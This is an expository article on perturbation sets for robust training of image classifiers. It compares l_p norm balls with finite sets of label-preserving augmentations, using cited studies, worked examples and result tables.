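# Norm balls and sets of label-preserving augmentations as perturbation sets for robust training of image classifiers

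## Robust training and the set of allowed changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Robust training teaches such a network to keep its answer when the picture changes a little. Before training, the designer chooses which changes to allow. The usual rule allows any change that moves no pixel value by more than a small fixed amount. A designer can also list transformations that leave the subject recognisable, such as a slight rotation or a change of tint, and train the network to withstand those.

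### Images, loss and ordinary training

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is stored as 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale each number to between 0 and 1 and treat the list as a vector x. The classifier f computes a score for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest score. How f computes the scores depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

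A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is close to zero when the network gives the true label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the expected loss,

E[ loss(f(x), y) ],

where E stands for the average over all the images and labels that the classifier might meet. Nobody has all of those, so in practice training minimises the average over the N labelled examples at hand. It does so in small steps: take a batch of images, work out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, and move it slightly.

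This recipe produces networks that do well on new pictures of the same kind but gives little protection against tampering. A change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network return the wrong label, and a picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε (epsilon) moves each one up or down by ε according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the total shifts by about 9.6, although no single value contributes more than about 0.003. Neural networks are not linear, so this calculation is only a guide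 to them, but it shows why a large number of pixels helps the attacker.

### Measuring the size of a change

To limit an attacker to small changes, one needs a measure of size. The standard family is the l_p norms. For an image x and an altered version x', *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) has the formula

||x' − x||_p = ( |x'_1 − x_1|^p + … + |x'_d − x_d|^p )^(1/p),

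where d is the number of pixel values. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest single difference dominates the sum, and in the limit the l_inf norm is simply the largest change to any pixel value.

The choice of p determines which changes count as small. Brightening all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an l_inf size of 0.03 and an l_2 size of 1.74, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 in both norms. The faint overall brightening is therefore much smaller than the single-value change under l_inf, but larger under l_2. Zhao views an l_inf limit as a model of many tiny changes and an l_2 limit as a model of a bounded total, and thinks neither matches human perception perfectly.

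### The perturbation set and the robust risk

Write U(x) for the perturbation set, the set of changed versions of x on which the classifier must still give x's label. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the examples that people consider equivalent to x. Robust training replaces the loss on x with the highest loss anywhere in this set, and minimises

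E[ max over x' in U(x) of loss(f(x'), y) ].

This expected worst-case loss is the robust risk. If U(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Adding members to U(x) cannot lower the robust risk, so the robust risk is never below the ordinary risk as long as U(x) includes the unchanged image. A norm ball around x always includes it, but a list of transformations must contain "no change" to guarantee this.

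The formula does not refer to pixels or distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formulation standard for neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first introduced the set as a general description of what the attacker may do, then chose the l_inf ball because it was already under study and suggested richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research. Later work has defined the set in other ways. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) kept the maximum but replaced "x plus a small perturbation" with the output of a model that can, for example, turn a sunny street scene into a snowy one. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on pairs of clean and altered pictures and let U(x) be everything the generator can produce from x within a limited range of its internal settings.

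The two choices that matter most here look like this:

- **Norm ball:** U(x) = { x' : ||x' − x||_p ≤ ε }
- **Augmentation set:** U(x) = { T_1(x), T_2(x), …, T_k(x) }

Two numbers, p and ε, fully describe the norm ball, which has the same shape around every image. It contains infinitely many images. Even if only 8-bit images are counted, an l_inf ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to about 10^3,780 of them, because each of the 3,072 values in the image can take up to 17 settings. The definition does not require the label to stay the same, and a large enough ball includes images that a person would label differently.

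An augmentation set has k members, each produced by a named transformation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on one such set. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. Their grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts gives 775 versions of each image, few enough to test them all. The grid only samples a continuous family of transformations, so angles and shifts between its points are not in the set.

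The transformations T_1 to T_k have to be label-preserving, meaning that a person would give the transformed picture the same label as before. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) build this condition into their definitions in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding*. They start from every picture that a transformation can produce as its settings vary, then keep only those that share the original's true label. The remaining pictures form a semantic neighbourhood, a perturbation set based on sameness of meaning, and an augmentation set is one way to build it. No formula gives the true label of an altered picture, so Yang and colleagues set the limits of their transformations by looking at the results, a method they call inefficient and risky.

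A low robust risk is a guarantee only about the images in U(x), so a network trained on one perturbation set can do badly on another. Engstrom and colleagues tested their grid of rotations and shifts on a network trained to resist l_inf changes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network classified only 1.2% of test images correctly under every rotation and shift in the grid, compared with 26% for a network with ordinary training.

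### Three ways to train on changed images

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from the member of U(x) with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues cast this as a min-max problem, a form they trace back to Abraham Wald's work on robust optimisation. The inner maximisation, which is the attacker's task, searches for the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. The two alternate throughout training because each weight update affects which change does the most harm. For a norm ball, the inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in repeated small steps inside the ball but can miss the true maximum. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, point out that finding the maximum exactly is infeasible during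 training, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Ordinary data augmentation is much older and more common than robust training. The trainer makes k transformed copies of each image and minimises their mean loss, (1/k) × [ loss(f(T_1(x)), y) + … + loss(f(T_k(x)), y) ], or draws one random copy at each step, which gives the same loss in expectation. The purpose is usually to improve accuracy on new images. A network can have a low mean loss and still have a very high loss on one copy in twenty.

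Worst-case augmentation keeps the transformed copies but replaces the mean of their losses with the maximum, max over i of loss(f(T_i(x)), y). This is the robust risk with an augmentation set as U(x), and *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) treats "worst-case augmentation" and "adversarial training" as synonyms. In *MaxUp*, Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) draw a few random copies of each image and update the weights only on the copy with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues do the same with ten random rotations and shifts. Both methods are cases of worst-of-k, and because they evaluate only the copies they draw, they too approximate the maximum over the full set from below.

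Gong and colleagues analyse the effect of replacing the average loss over the copies with the maximum when the copies differ from x by a little random Gaussian noise. To a first approximation, adding noise z to the image changes the loss by g · z, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Noise is as likely to point along g as against it, so these changes cancel in the average, leaving the ordinary loss plus a much smaller correction. The maximum instead selects the copy with the largest g · z. With m copies and noise of standard deviation σ, the expected worst loss exceeds the ordinary loss by an amount proportional to σ × √(log m) × ||g||_2. Minimising the worst loss therefore pushes the network towards small gradients, so that the loss changes slowly as the pixels change. Because √(log m) grows very slowly, extra copies soon add little. The derivation is for Gaussian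 noise and does not apply directly to rotations or colour changes, which move an image in a few particular directions and often a long way.

Engstrom and colleagues measured robustness to rotations and shifts. Their figures below give the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The last column, grid accuracy, is the percentage classified correctly under every transformation in the grid.

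| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | One random transformation | Every transformation in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

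On CIFAR-10, averaging over random copies gave most of the gain, and taking the maximum added about ten points. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, random augmentation raised accuracy on random transformations by five points but left grid accuracy almost unchanged, while worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by more than twenty points. How well an average can replace a maximum seems to depend heavily on the data.

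### Who picks the change

The table also separates two situations that people tend to conflate when they discuss "robustness". A photograph may be tilted because somebody held the camera carelessly, or because an attacker tried 775 versions and sent the one that the network misclassified. The set of possible pictures is the same in both cases, but the standard CIFAR-10 network is 61% accurate in the first case and 3% accurate in the second.

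*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses this distinction in formulas. It defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer averaged over corruptions that are not chosen based on the classifier, such as fog, blur and sensor noise, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. It defines adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change for that classifier. Read literally, the adversarial formula uses a single change for all images. The robust risk above is stricter because it allows a different change for each image.

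Even a deliberate attacker may face different limits, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) compares to the rules of a game. Under one rule, the attacker receives a picture and may alter it only in ways that people cannot see. Small norm balls are meant to model this case. A looser rule permits any change that preserves the content, including rotations, colour changes and many others that no finite list will contain. A still looser rule lets the attacker submit any picture with the required content, so there is no original image around which to define a set U(x).

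Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it labels every member of U(x) correctly, so the figure is meaningless unless the set is stated. For a norm ball, researchers mostly report accuracy against particular attacks, and a stronger attack may later lower the number. For a finite augmentation set, they can test every member and compute robust accuracy exactly.

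### The case for a finite list

One argument for augmentation sets is that they define closeness by what images show, so a transformed image can count as close to the original even if its pixel values are very different. This holds only if each transformation preserves the label of every image the trainer applies it to.

A finite list can also keep the computation for the worst-case step low. Gong and colleagues report no significant overhead from evaluating a few copies, typically four, and updating on the worst. But Engstrom and colleagues put the computation for ten copies at roughly six times that of standard training. Searching all 775 grid points at every step would take hundreds of times as much computation as standard training.

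The remaining claim, that the resulting robustness is useful, is the most important and the least supported by the mathematics. To be useful, the robustness must extend beyond the k listed changes to others, whether an attacker computes them pixel by pixel or a new camera introduces them by accident. The robust risk does not measure performance on pictures outside U(x), so only experiments can show whether training on the listed changes helps with them.

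## How pixel distance and meaning differ

Pixel distance often does not track what a picture shows, so a norm ball can be a poor stand-in for the set of pictures with the same content. Some changes that nobody would notice move a picture far outside the ball, while the ball can also contain pictures that show something else.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

If a black 32 by 32 colour image contains a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel to the right turns the old column black and the new one white. Each column has 32 pixels with three values each, so 192 of the image's 3,072 values change, each by 1. The l_inf distance between the two images is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the l_2 distance is √192, or about 13.9. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.03) in l_inf and 0.5 in l_2, so the shift is about 32 times the l_inf budget and 28 times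 the l_2 budget.

Moving the line by ten pixels gives the same distances as moving it by one. Erasing it changes 96 values, an l_2 distance of about 9.8, so an empty picture is closer to the original in l_2 distance than a picture with the line moved one pixel.

The sharp edge makes this an extreme case, but a one-pixel shift can exceed 8/255 even in a smooth image. If brightness rises evenly from black at the left of the image to white at the right, the shift changes nearly every value by 1/31, or 0.032, which is slightly more than 8/255. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that a person would hardly notice a one-pixel shift, yet for most images it is a large change in any l_p norm.

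Blur and noise can be large in l_inf without changing an image's label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies noise, motion blur and a saturation change to an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip, each with an l_inf size of 240/255. All three preserve the label, while another change of the same size turns the picture into a different class. The paper also measures 150 corruptions (30 styles at five severities each) on 5,000 photographs, and many are as large in l_inf as the difference between two photographs of different classes. An l_inf limit tight enough to exclude changes of class therefore also excludes a good deal of harmless blur and noise.

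Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. In a test on MNIST, *Motivating the Rules of the Game* let an attacker change only background pixels away from the digit's strokes. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand l_inf changes of up to 0.3 classified none of the resulting images correctly. These images were so far from the originals that a ball large enough to contain them would also have contained images of other digits.

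### Changed labels inside the ball

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for images inside the norm ball that people would label differently from the original. They chose MNIST because many researchers considered robustness on it nearly solved. For each test digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits until it found a close match. It then brought the test digit's pixel values as close to that match as a limit of 0.3 per pixel allowed. A variant limited the number of changed pixels instead, and changed about 26 of the 784 on average.

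Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Jacobsen and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. All forty agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the task itself was easy. For the 0.3 limit, 14% of labels changed according to the paper's text, but 21% according to its table. For the variant that counts changed pixels, the figures are 48% and 55%. The higher figures may include images for which a new digit got the most votes but less than 70% of them.

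Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the study to a limit of 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. The first two result columns below show how often people saw a new digit, and the last two show how often a network agreed with them on the pictures whose label had changed.

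| Limit on each pixel value | New digit, automatic edits | New digit, edits by hand | Agreement, ordinary network | Agreement, PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The PGD-trained network had learned to ignore changes of up to 0.3, and at that limit it recognized none of the new digits. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. However, the comparison with ordinary training uses few images, and in the 2019 version of the study the ordinary network also recognized none of the new digits at 0.3.

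The clearest case is a network that was proved to give the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only the original digit's label, and people no longer saw that digit in many of the edited images.

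A network can learn such behaviour and still score well because MNIST contains few pictures that would expose it. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every value above 0.5 into white and everything else into black. Hardly any change smaller than 0.5 affects its output on MNIST, so it is extremely robust in l_inf. But it also erases a grey stroke that makes a person read a 1 as a 4. Tramèr and colleagues add that a classifier can also be misled by simple statistics such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives l_inf changes of 0.4 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

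They also tried combining the two types of perturbation set as a remedy. During training, an attacker slightly rotated and shifted each digit, then added an l_inf change. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often on the altered digits. The networks were also harder to train to high robust accuracy at large limits, which is desirable because some of the required labels are wrong. At large limits, their labels still matched people's less often than an ordinary network's did.

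Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255 for colour images, so these results could be specific to MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against their most robust CIFAR-10 network at the usual limit. Under attack, the network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly and failed on the other 2,629. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and stated whether their confidence was high or low. Afterwards, the three people labelled the unaltered versions.

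Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and a majority of the raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack had in effect changed the image's class. The raters could not clearly recognise anything in the rest. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

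The 727 images make up about 7% of the test set. All three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions averaged below 90%, so some of the 727 were probably hard to read before the attack. However, AutoAttack searches for pictures that fool the network, not for changes of label, so the balls around other test images may well contain invalid pictures that it did not find.

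Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. This is closer to an upper limit, because it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody in the study labelled. They predict that the robust accuracy of networks will level off at a similar figure, about 90%, however much computation goes into training. If both estimates are roughly right, networks cannot achieve a perfect score on this benchmark, and one that did would be giving labels that people reject.

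In larger photographs, too, a small l_2 change can replace the object. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball in an ImageNet picture with a strawberry, a change with an l_2 size of 23.2, and compared it with a nearly invisible change of size 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of size 19. They expect such changes to be possible in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small l_2 change.

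### Why one radius does not suit every image

Tramèr and colleagues generalise these examples. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new label. Unless pixel distance ranks pictures by meaning, some picture with the old label lies farther from x than ε*(x). A ball with a radius below ε*(x) leaves that picture out, while one with a radius above ε*(x) includes a picture with a new label. Robust training then penalises the network for labelling this second picture correctly.

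Suppose the task is to tell pictures of a white line from empty ones. The l_2 distance from the original picture of the line is 9.8 for the empty picture and 13.9 for the shifted line, so every l_2 ball around the original that includes the shifted line also includes the empty picture.

A better measure of distance would avoid the dilemma, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is perfect, or aligned, if for any picture x, every picture with the same label is closer to x than any picture with a different label. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. A distance could still be better than l_2 without being aligned. Several groups have used neural networks to measure perceptual similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that these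 measures are themselves open to adversarial attack.

Even where small balls are safe, how large they can be varies from image to image. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) illustrate this in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* with four points in the plane. On the left, two points with different labels lie 0.2 apart, at heights 0.9 and 1.1. On the right, two more points with different labels lie 1.1 apart, at heights 0.9 and 2. A single radius for all four cannot exceed 0.1, or the balls on the left would overlap. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is at least 0.1 from every point, but it passes only 0.1 above the lower point on the right, where a boundary could be 0.55 from both points.

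Chowdhury and Urner construct a problem with unambiguous labels in which a radius just above the safe value makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. The construction is artificial, but Jacobsen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in practice. Some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that is safe for one pair can be too large for another.

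### Fitting the set to the data

Chowdhury and Urner propose setting the radius separately for each training image. They measure the distance ρ(x) from each image x to the nearest training image with another label, and draw a ball of radius c × ρ(x) around x. If c is at most 1/2, balls around images with different labels never overlap, because neither reaches more than halfway to the other's centre. They then add randomly drawn points from each ball to the training data.

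They prove that with this augmentation, given clear labels and enough data, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, still falls below any chosen level. The proof has little bearing on photographs, though, because the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as 3^d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that is more than 10^1,400. Their experiments use synthetic data.

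*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the norm ball around each training image x with the Voronoi cell of x, which needs no radius. The cell is the set of all images closer to x than to any other training image. Cells are small where classes lie close together and large elsewhere, and together they fill the space without overlapping. In practice the method checks only the ten nearest training images from each of the other classes. The attacker takes gradient steps from x and stops when the next step would bring the image closer to one of those training images than to x.

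The argument for cells assumes that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. A robust classifier should be correct in a layer around that surface, but balls around the training images cover only a tiny part of the layer when pixel space has many more dimensions than the surface. In one example with two flat k-dimensional surfaces, training that guarantees correctness only inside the balls needs more data than a nearest-neighbour classifier, by a factor that grows like 2^(k/2).

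On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Voronoi network matched the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network up to an l_inf limit of 0.3, the limit used to train the latter. At 0.4, the Voronoi network scored 76.3% and the other 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, the two networks tied on accuracy averaged over a range of limits, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on unchanged images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two simple gradient attacks, so stronger ones might lower these scores. The MNIST result also looks less impressive given the later human study, in which people saw a new digit in 88% of the handmade edits at 0.4. Some of the 76.3% may come from keeping the original label on images that people would read as a different digit.

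Muthukumar and colleagues let the limit depend on direction as well as on the image. From each training image x, they draw lines to images of other classes and treat these as unsafe directions. A change counts as threatening only to the extent that it moves x along one of them. If z is an image from another class and u_z is the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1, the threat of a change δ is

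max over z of max(0, δ · u_z) / ( ½ × ||z − x||_2 ).

δ · u_z measures how far δ moves x towards z. A threat of 1 means that δ moves x half the distance to z, and moving away from z adds nothing to the threat. On ImageNet, z ranges over 50 representative images from each of the other classes, almost 50,000 images. For any limit on the threat, the allowed changes form a convex set with flat sides, so existing gradient attacks can work inside it.

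This measure separates harmless corruptions from class changes much better than l_inf does. Most blur and noise corruptions have a threat below 1 even when their l_inf size is large, but severe weather effects and contrast changes often exceed 1. The class changes in this test were easy to detect because each replaced the whole photograph with another. Swapping a goldfinch for a pineapple while keeping the background the same would be a harder test.

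Muthukumar and colleagues also re-scored six robust ImageNet classifiers. They attacked each one with l_inf changes of up to 16/255, then projected the results onto the new set. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the weakest one's from 4% to 17%. They see this as a sign that the new set excludes unsafe changes. But any extra restriction on an attacker should raise accuracy, and an attack designed for the new set might lower it again.

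The adapted radius, the Voronoi cell and the directional threat all start from pixel differences, and all three exclude the shifted white line. Suppose the training data include the empty picture under another label, 9.8 away from the original line. An adapted ball with half that distance as its radius, 4.9, does not reach the shifted line, which is 13.9 away. The shifted line is also outside the Voronoi cell because it is closer to the empty picture than to the original. Under the directional measure, moving the line removes the original white column just as erasing it does, so both changes have a threat of 2. Pixel values alone don't show that the shift is harmless, so somebody has to supply the knowledge that moving a line doesn't change its label.

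All three methods also rely on the training data to determine where other classes begin. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that their altered digits would not appear even in an unlimited supply of MNIST-style digits. A ball or cell based on the distance to real digits can therefore still be too large.

### What the norm ball does well

The norm ball is still useful because its definition is exact. Given p, ε and two images, anyone can quickly check whether one lies in the ball around the other. Two research groups that report accuracy at 8/255 mean the same set. By contrast, the studies above had to ask people whether two images had the same meaning.

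The ball also needs no list of transformations, so it works for any numeric input, including medical scans or sensor readings for which nobody knows a reliable set of label-preserving changes. It contains every change below its limit, including those that someone writing a list might forget. Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, the angle and the two offsets. An l_inf ball around a CIFAR-10 image extends in all 3,072 dimensions, so it includes the faint, patternless changes found in classic adversarial examples, which no list of rotations contains.

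A norm ball suits PGD because it permits a small step in whatever direction raises the loss. If a step leaves an l_inf ball, PGD returns to it by clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. For an l_2 ball, it scales the whole change down to length ε. The simple geometry also lets researchers compute certificates, which are proofs that no image in the ball changes the classifier's answer. Muthukumar and colleagues, who set out to replace the l_p norms, still call them a natural starting point for these reasons.

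Small norm balls also mostly preserve labels. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the attacked test images invalid, so the network should have kept its answer on more than 90% of them. A classifier that fails on those valid images has a real fault, although passing the test proves little about rotations or fog. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* describes this approach as extending a known label to nearby points, which allows automatic testing on images that nobody has labelled. According to the same paper, l_p adversarial examples were introduced as a toy problem with easy evaluation, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems, but as of 2018 they had not.

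### Which attacks are realistic

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* is most critical of the many papers that justify the norm ball on security grounds. It counts well over fifty papers that confine the attacker to a small l_p ball, then looks for a real system that somebody would attack this way. It finds no compelling example in which the attacker's change has to be invisible.

The usual example is a stop sign with subtle marks that mislead a self-driving car. A vandal could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to evade traffic cameras can spray the number plate so that it overexposes in photographs, which also stops a human reviewer from reading it. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches do have to evade automatic detection, but their viewers tolerate cropping, added borders or a recording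 filmed off a television screen. These changes preserve the content but are very large in pixel distance.

An attacker who can choose which images to submit may not need to alter them. Any classifier with less than perfect clean accuracy misclassifies some ordinary images, so the attacker can keep submitting different ones until one is misclassified. Many defences against small l_p changes reduce clean accuracy, which makes the classifier more vulnerable to this attack. The paper therefore recommends that researchers who claim a security benefit name a real system and describe what its attackers can do.

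Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, who helped introduce the l_p problem, disagrees with part of this in the paper itself. He thinks the share of pictures on which a classifier fails matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find a failure, repeat it and reuse it against other classifiers. A single gradient step produces only one picture for each image, a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, yet it reliably fools most undefended networks. He adds that an ordinary test set does not reproduce the conditions in which a system will operate, which may include an attacker some of the time.

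Goodfellow suggests choosing a classifier based on how often attacks are likely. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended network does better overall than the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from an attacker who uses l_inf changes. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help with security, even if no current attacker is limited to a norm ball. This argument depends on lessons from norm balls carrying over to other kinds of changes.

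## Building a set of label-preserving changes

To build an augmentation set, a designer chooses which kinds of change to allow, such as rotation or dimming, and how far each can go before a person would label the picture differently. The designer then turns the allowed range into a list of settings, either by taking values at regular intervals or by drawing them at random.

### Setting the limits

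Yang and colleagues write a transformation as A(θ, x), where x is the image and θ (theta) is the setting, such as an angle. If θ runs through all its possible values Θ, the resulting pictures form the augmentation neighbourhood of x,

A(x) = { A(θ, x) : θ in Θ }.

For rotation, Θ is a full turn, so the augmentation neighbourhood of a handwritten 6 includes an upside-down copy that looks like a 9. Now let Γ(x) be the set of all images with the same true label as x. The consistency augmentation neighbourhood is the part of A(x) on which the label holds,

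A(x) ∩ Γ(x),

and it leaves out the upside-down 6. An augmentation set is label-preserving if all its members lie in this smaller neighbourhood.

The smaller neighbourhood differs from image to image and may consist of several separate ranges. An 8 keeps its label when rotated by about 0 or 180 degrees, but at 90 degrees it looks like an infinity sign. A single range for a whole dataset has to suit the class whose label changes most easily, so it excludes harmless changes to the other classes. Yang and colleagues, who set their limits by eye, warn that the accepted range may be too narrow. Their method also depends on every setting between two acceptable limits being acceptable.

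A digit that stays legible after dimming, blurring or a loss of contrast alone may become illegible after all three. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the label condition to the final image in a chain of transformations.

Wider limits also have a statistical drawback. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gap between a network's loss on its augmented training data and its expected loss on new, unaltered images. The bound has three terms: the mismatch between original and augmented images, the network's dependence on its particular training images, and its dependence on the particular transformations drawn. The paper measures the width of the limits by the group diameter, the largest displacement that any allowed transformation can cause in the space of images. A larger diameter does more to reduce overfitting but increases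 the mismatch, so the paper recommends moderate values.

That fits common experience with augmentation, but the diameter is a distance between images, so, as with the shifted white line, we cannot tell from it whether the label is still correct.

### Counting the copies

Each new parameter multiplies the number of copies, so applying ten brightness levels to each of Engstrom and colleagues' 775 combinations of shift and angle would make 7,750 copies.

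The set grows faster when operations are chained. Applying one, two or three of nine operations in a row, with repeats allowed, gives 9 + 9² + 9³ = 819 sequences, without counting different strengths. If each operation has ten strengths, there are 90 options at every step and 90 + 90² + 90³ = 737,190 copies per image. Order matters because shifting a picture and then rotating it about its centre gives a different result from rotating it first. Yang and colleagues note that m transformations, each used once, can be applied in m! orders. For nine transformations, that is 362,880.

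All these sets are finite, and so is a norm ball if one counts only 8-bit images, but a finite set is useful in practice only if a computer can check every element. Testing 775 copies of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 7.75 million classifications, which is manageable. Testing 737,190 copies of each takes 7.4 billion. Training repeats the search at every step, so even 775 copies are usually too many there. When the list is too long to search, the trainer can only sample from it, as from a continuous family, and can no longer find the exact maximum loss, which was the advantage of a finite list.

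How closely a list covers its continuous family depends on the size of the image. The 31 angles in Engstrom and colleagues' grid are 2 degrees apart. A 2-degree rotation moves the edge of a 32-pixel image by about half a pixel, but it moves the edge of a 224-pixel photograph, a common size for ImageNet networks, by nearly four. Five shifts spread over a fifth of the width are 1.6 pixels apart in the small image and about 11 pixels apart in the photograph. A grid with one-pixel and half-degree steps would need 45 × 45 × 121 = 245,025 copies of the photograph.

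The usual alternative is to draw n transformations at random. In the bound by Bouyahia and colleagues, the sampling term has a factor of 1/√n, so more draws tend to help. But the bound applies to the average loss. The maximum loss depends on the worst transformation, which all n draws may miss.

### Sets learned from pictures

Unlike rotation, changes such as snowfall and late-afternoon light have no formula. If examples of such a change exist, a designer can train a generator to imitate it.

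Wong and Kolter start from pairs, each consisting of an image x and an altered version of it. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder takes both pictures and summarises the alteration as a short list of numbers z, the latent code. The decoder g rebuilds the altered picture from x and z. The third network predicts from x alone which codes are likely, and a penalty in the loss keeps the encoder's codes close to that prediction. After training, the perturbation set is

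U(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u, ||u||_2 ≤ ε },

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the predicted centre and spread of the codes. This is an l_2 ball in the space of codes, so PGD works there just as it does on pixels. Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest distance from the centre that any pair in a held-out sample needs.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used twelve common corruptions at the highest severity: blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier labelled correctly. "New corruptions" are three effects absent from training. For the last two columns, PGD searched the learned set for the version of each image with the highest loss, using a different radius for each column. Half of the real corruptions have codes within the smaller radius, and three quarters have codes within the larger one.

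| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random generator outputs | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On the worst generator outputs | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on random outputs of the generator worked better than training on the corrupted images themselves, perhaps because the generator also produces blends of two corruptions. Searching for the worst output made almost no difference on ordinary corruptions but added 12 points at the larger radius. The worst-case results are biased toward the last two rows, because the same generator produced both the training images and the attack.

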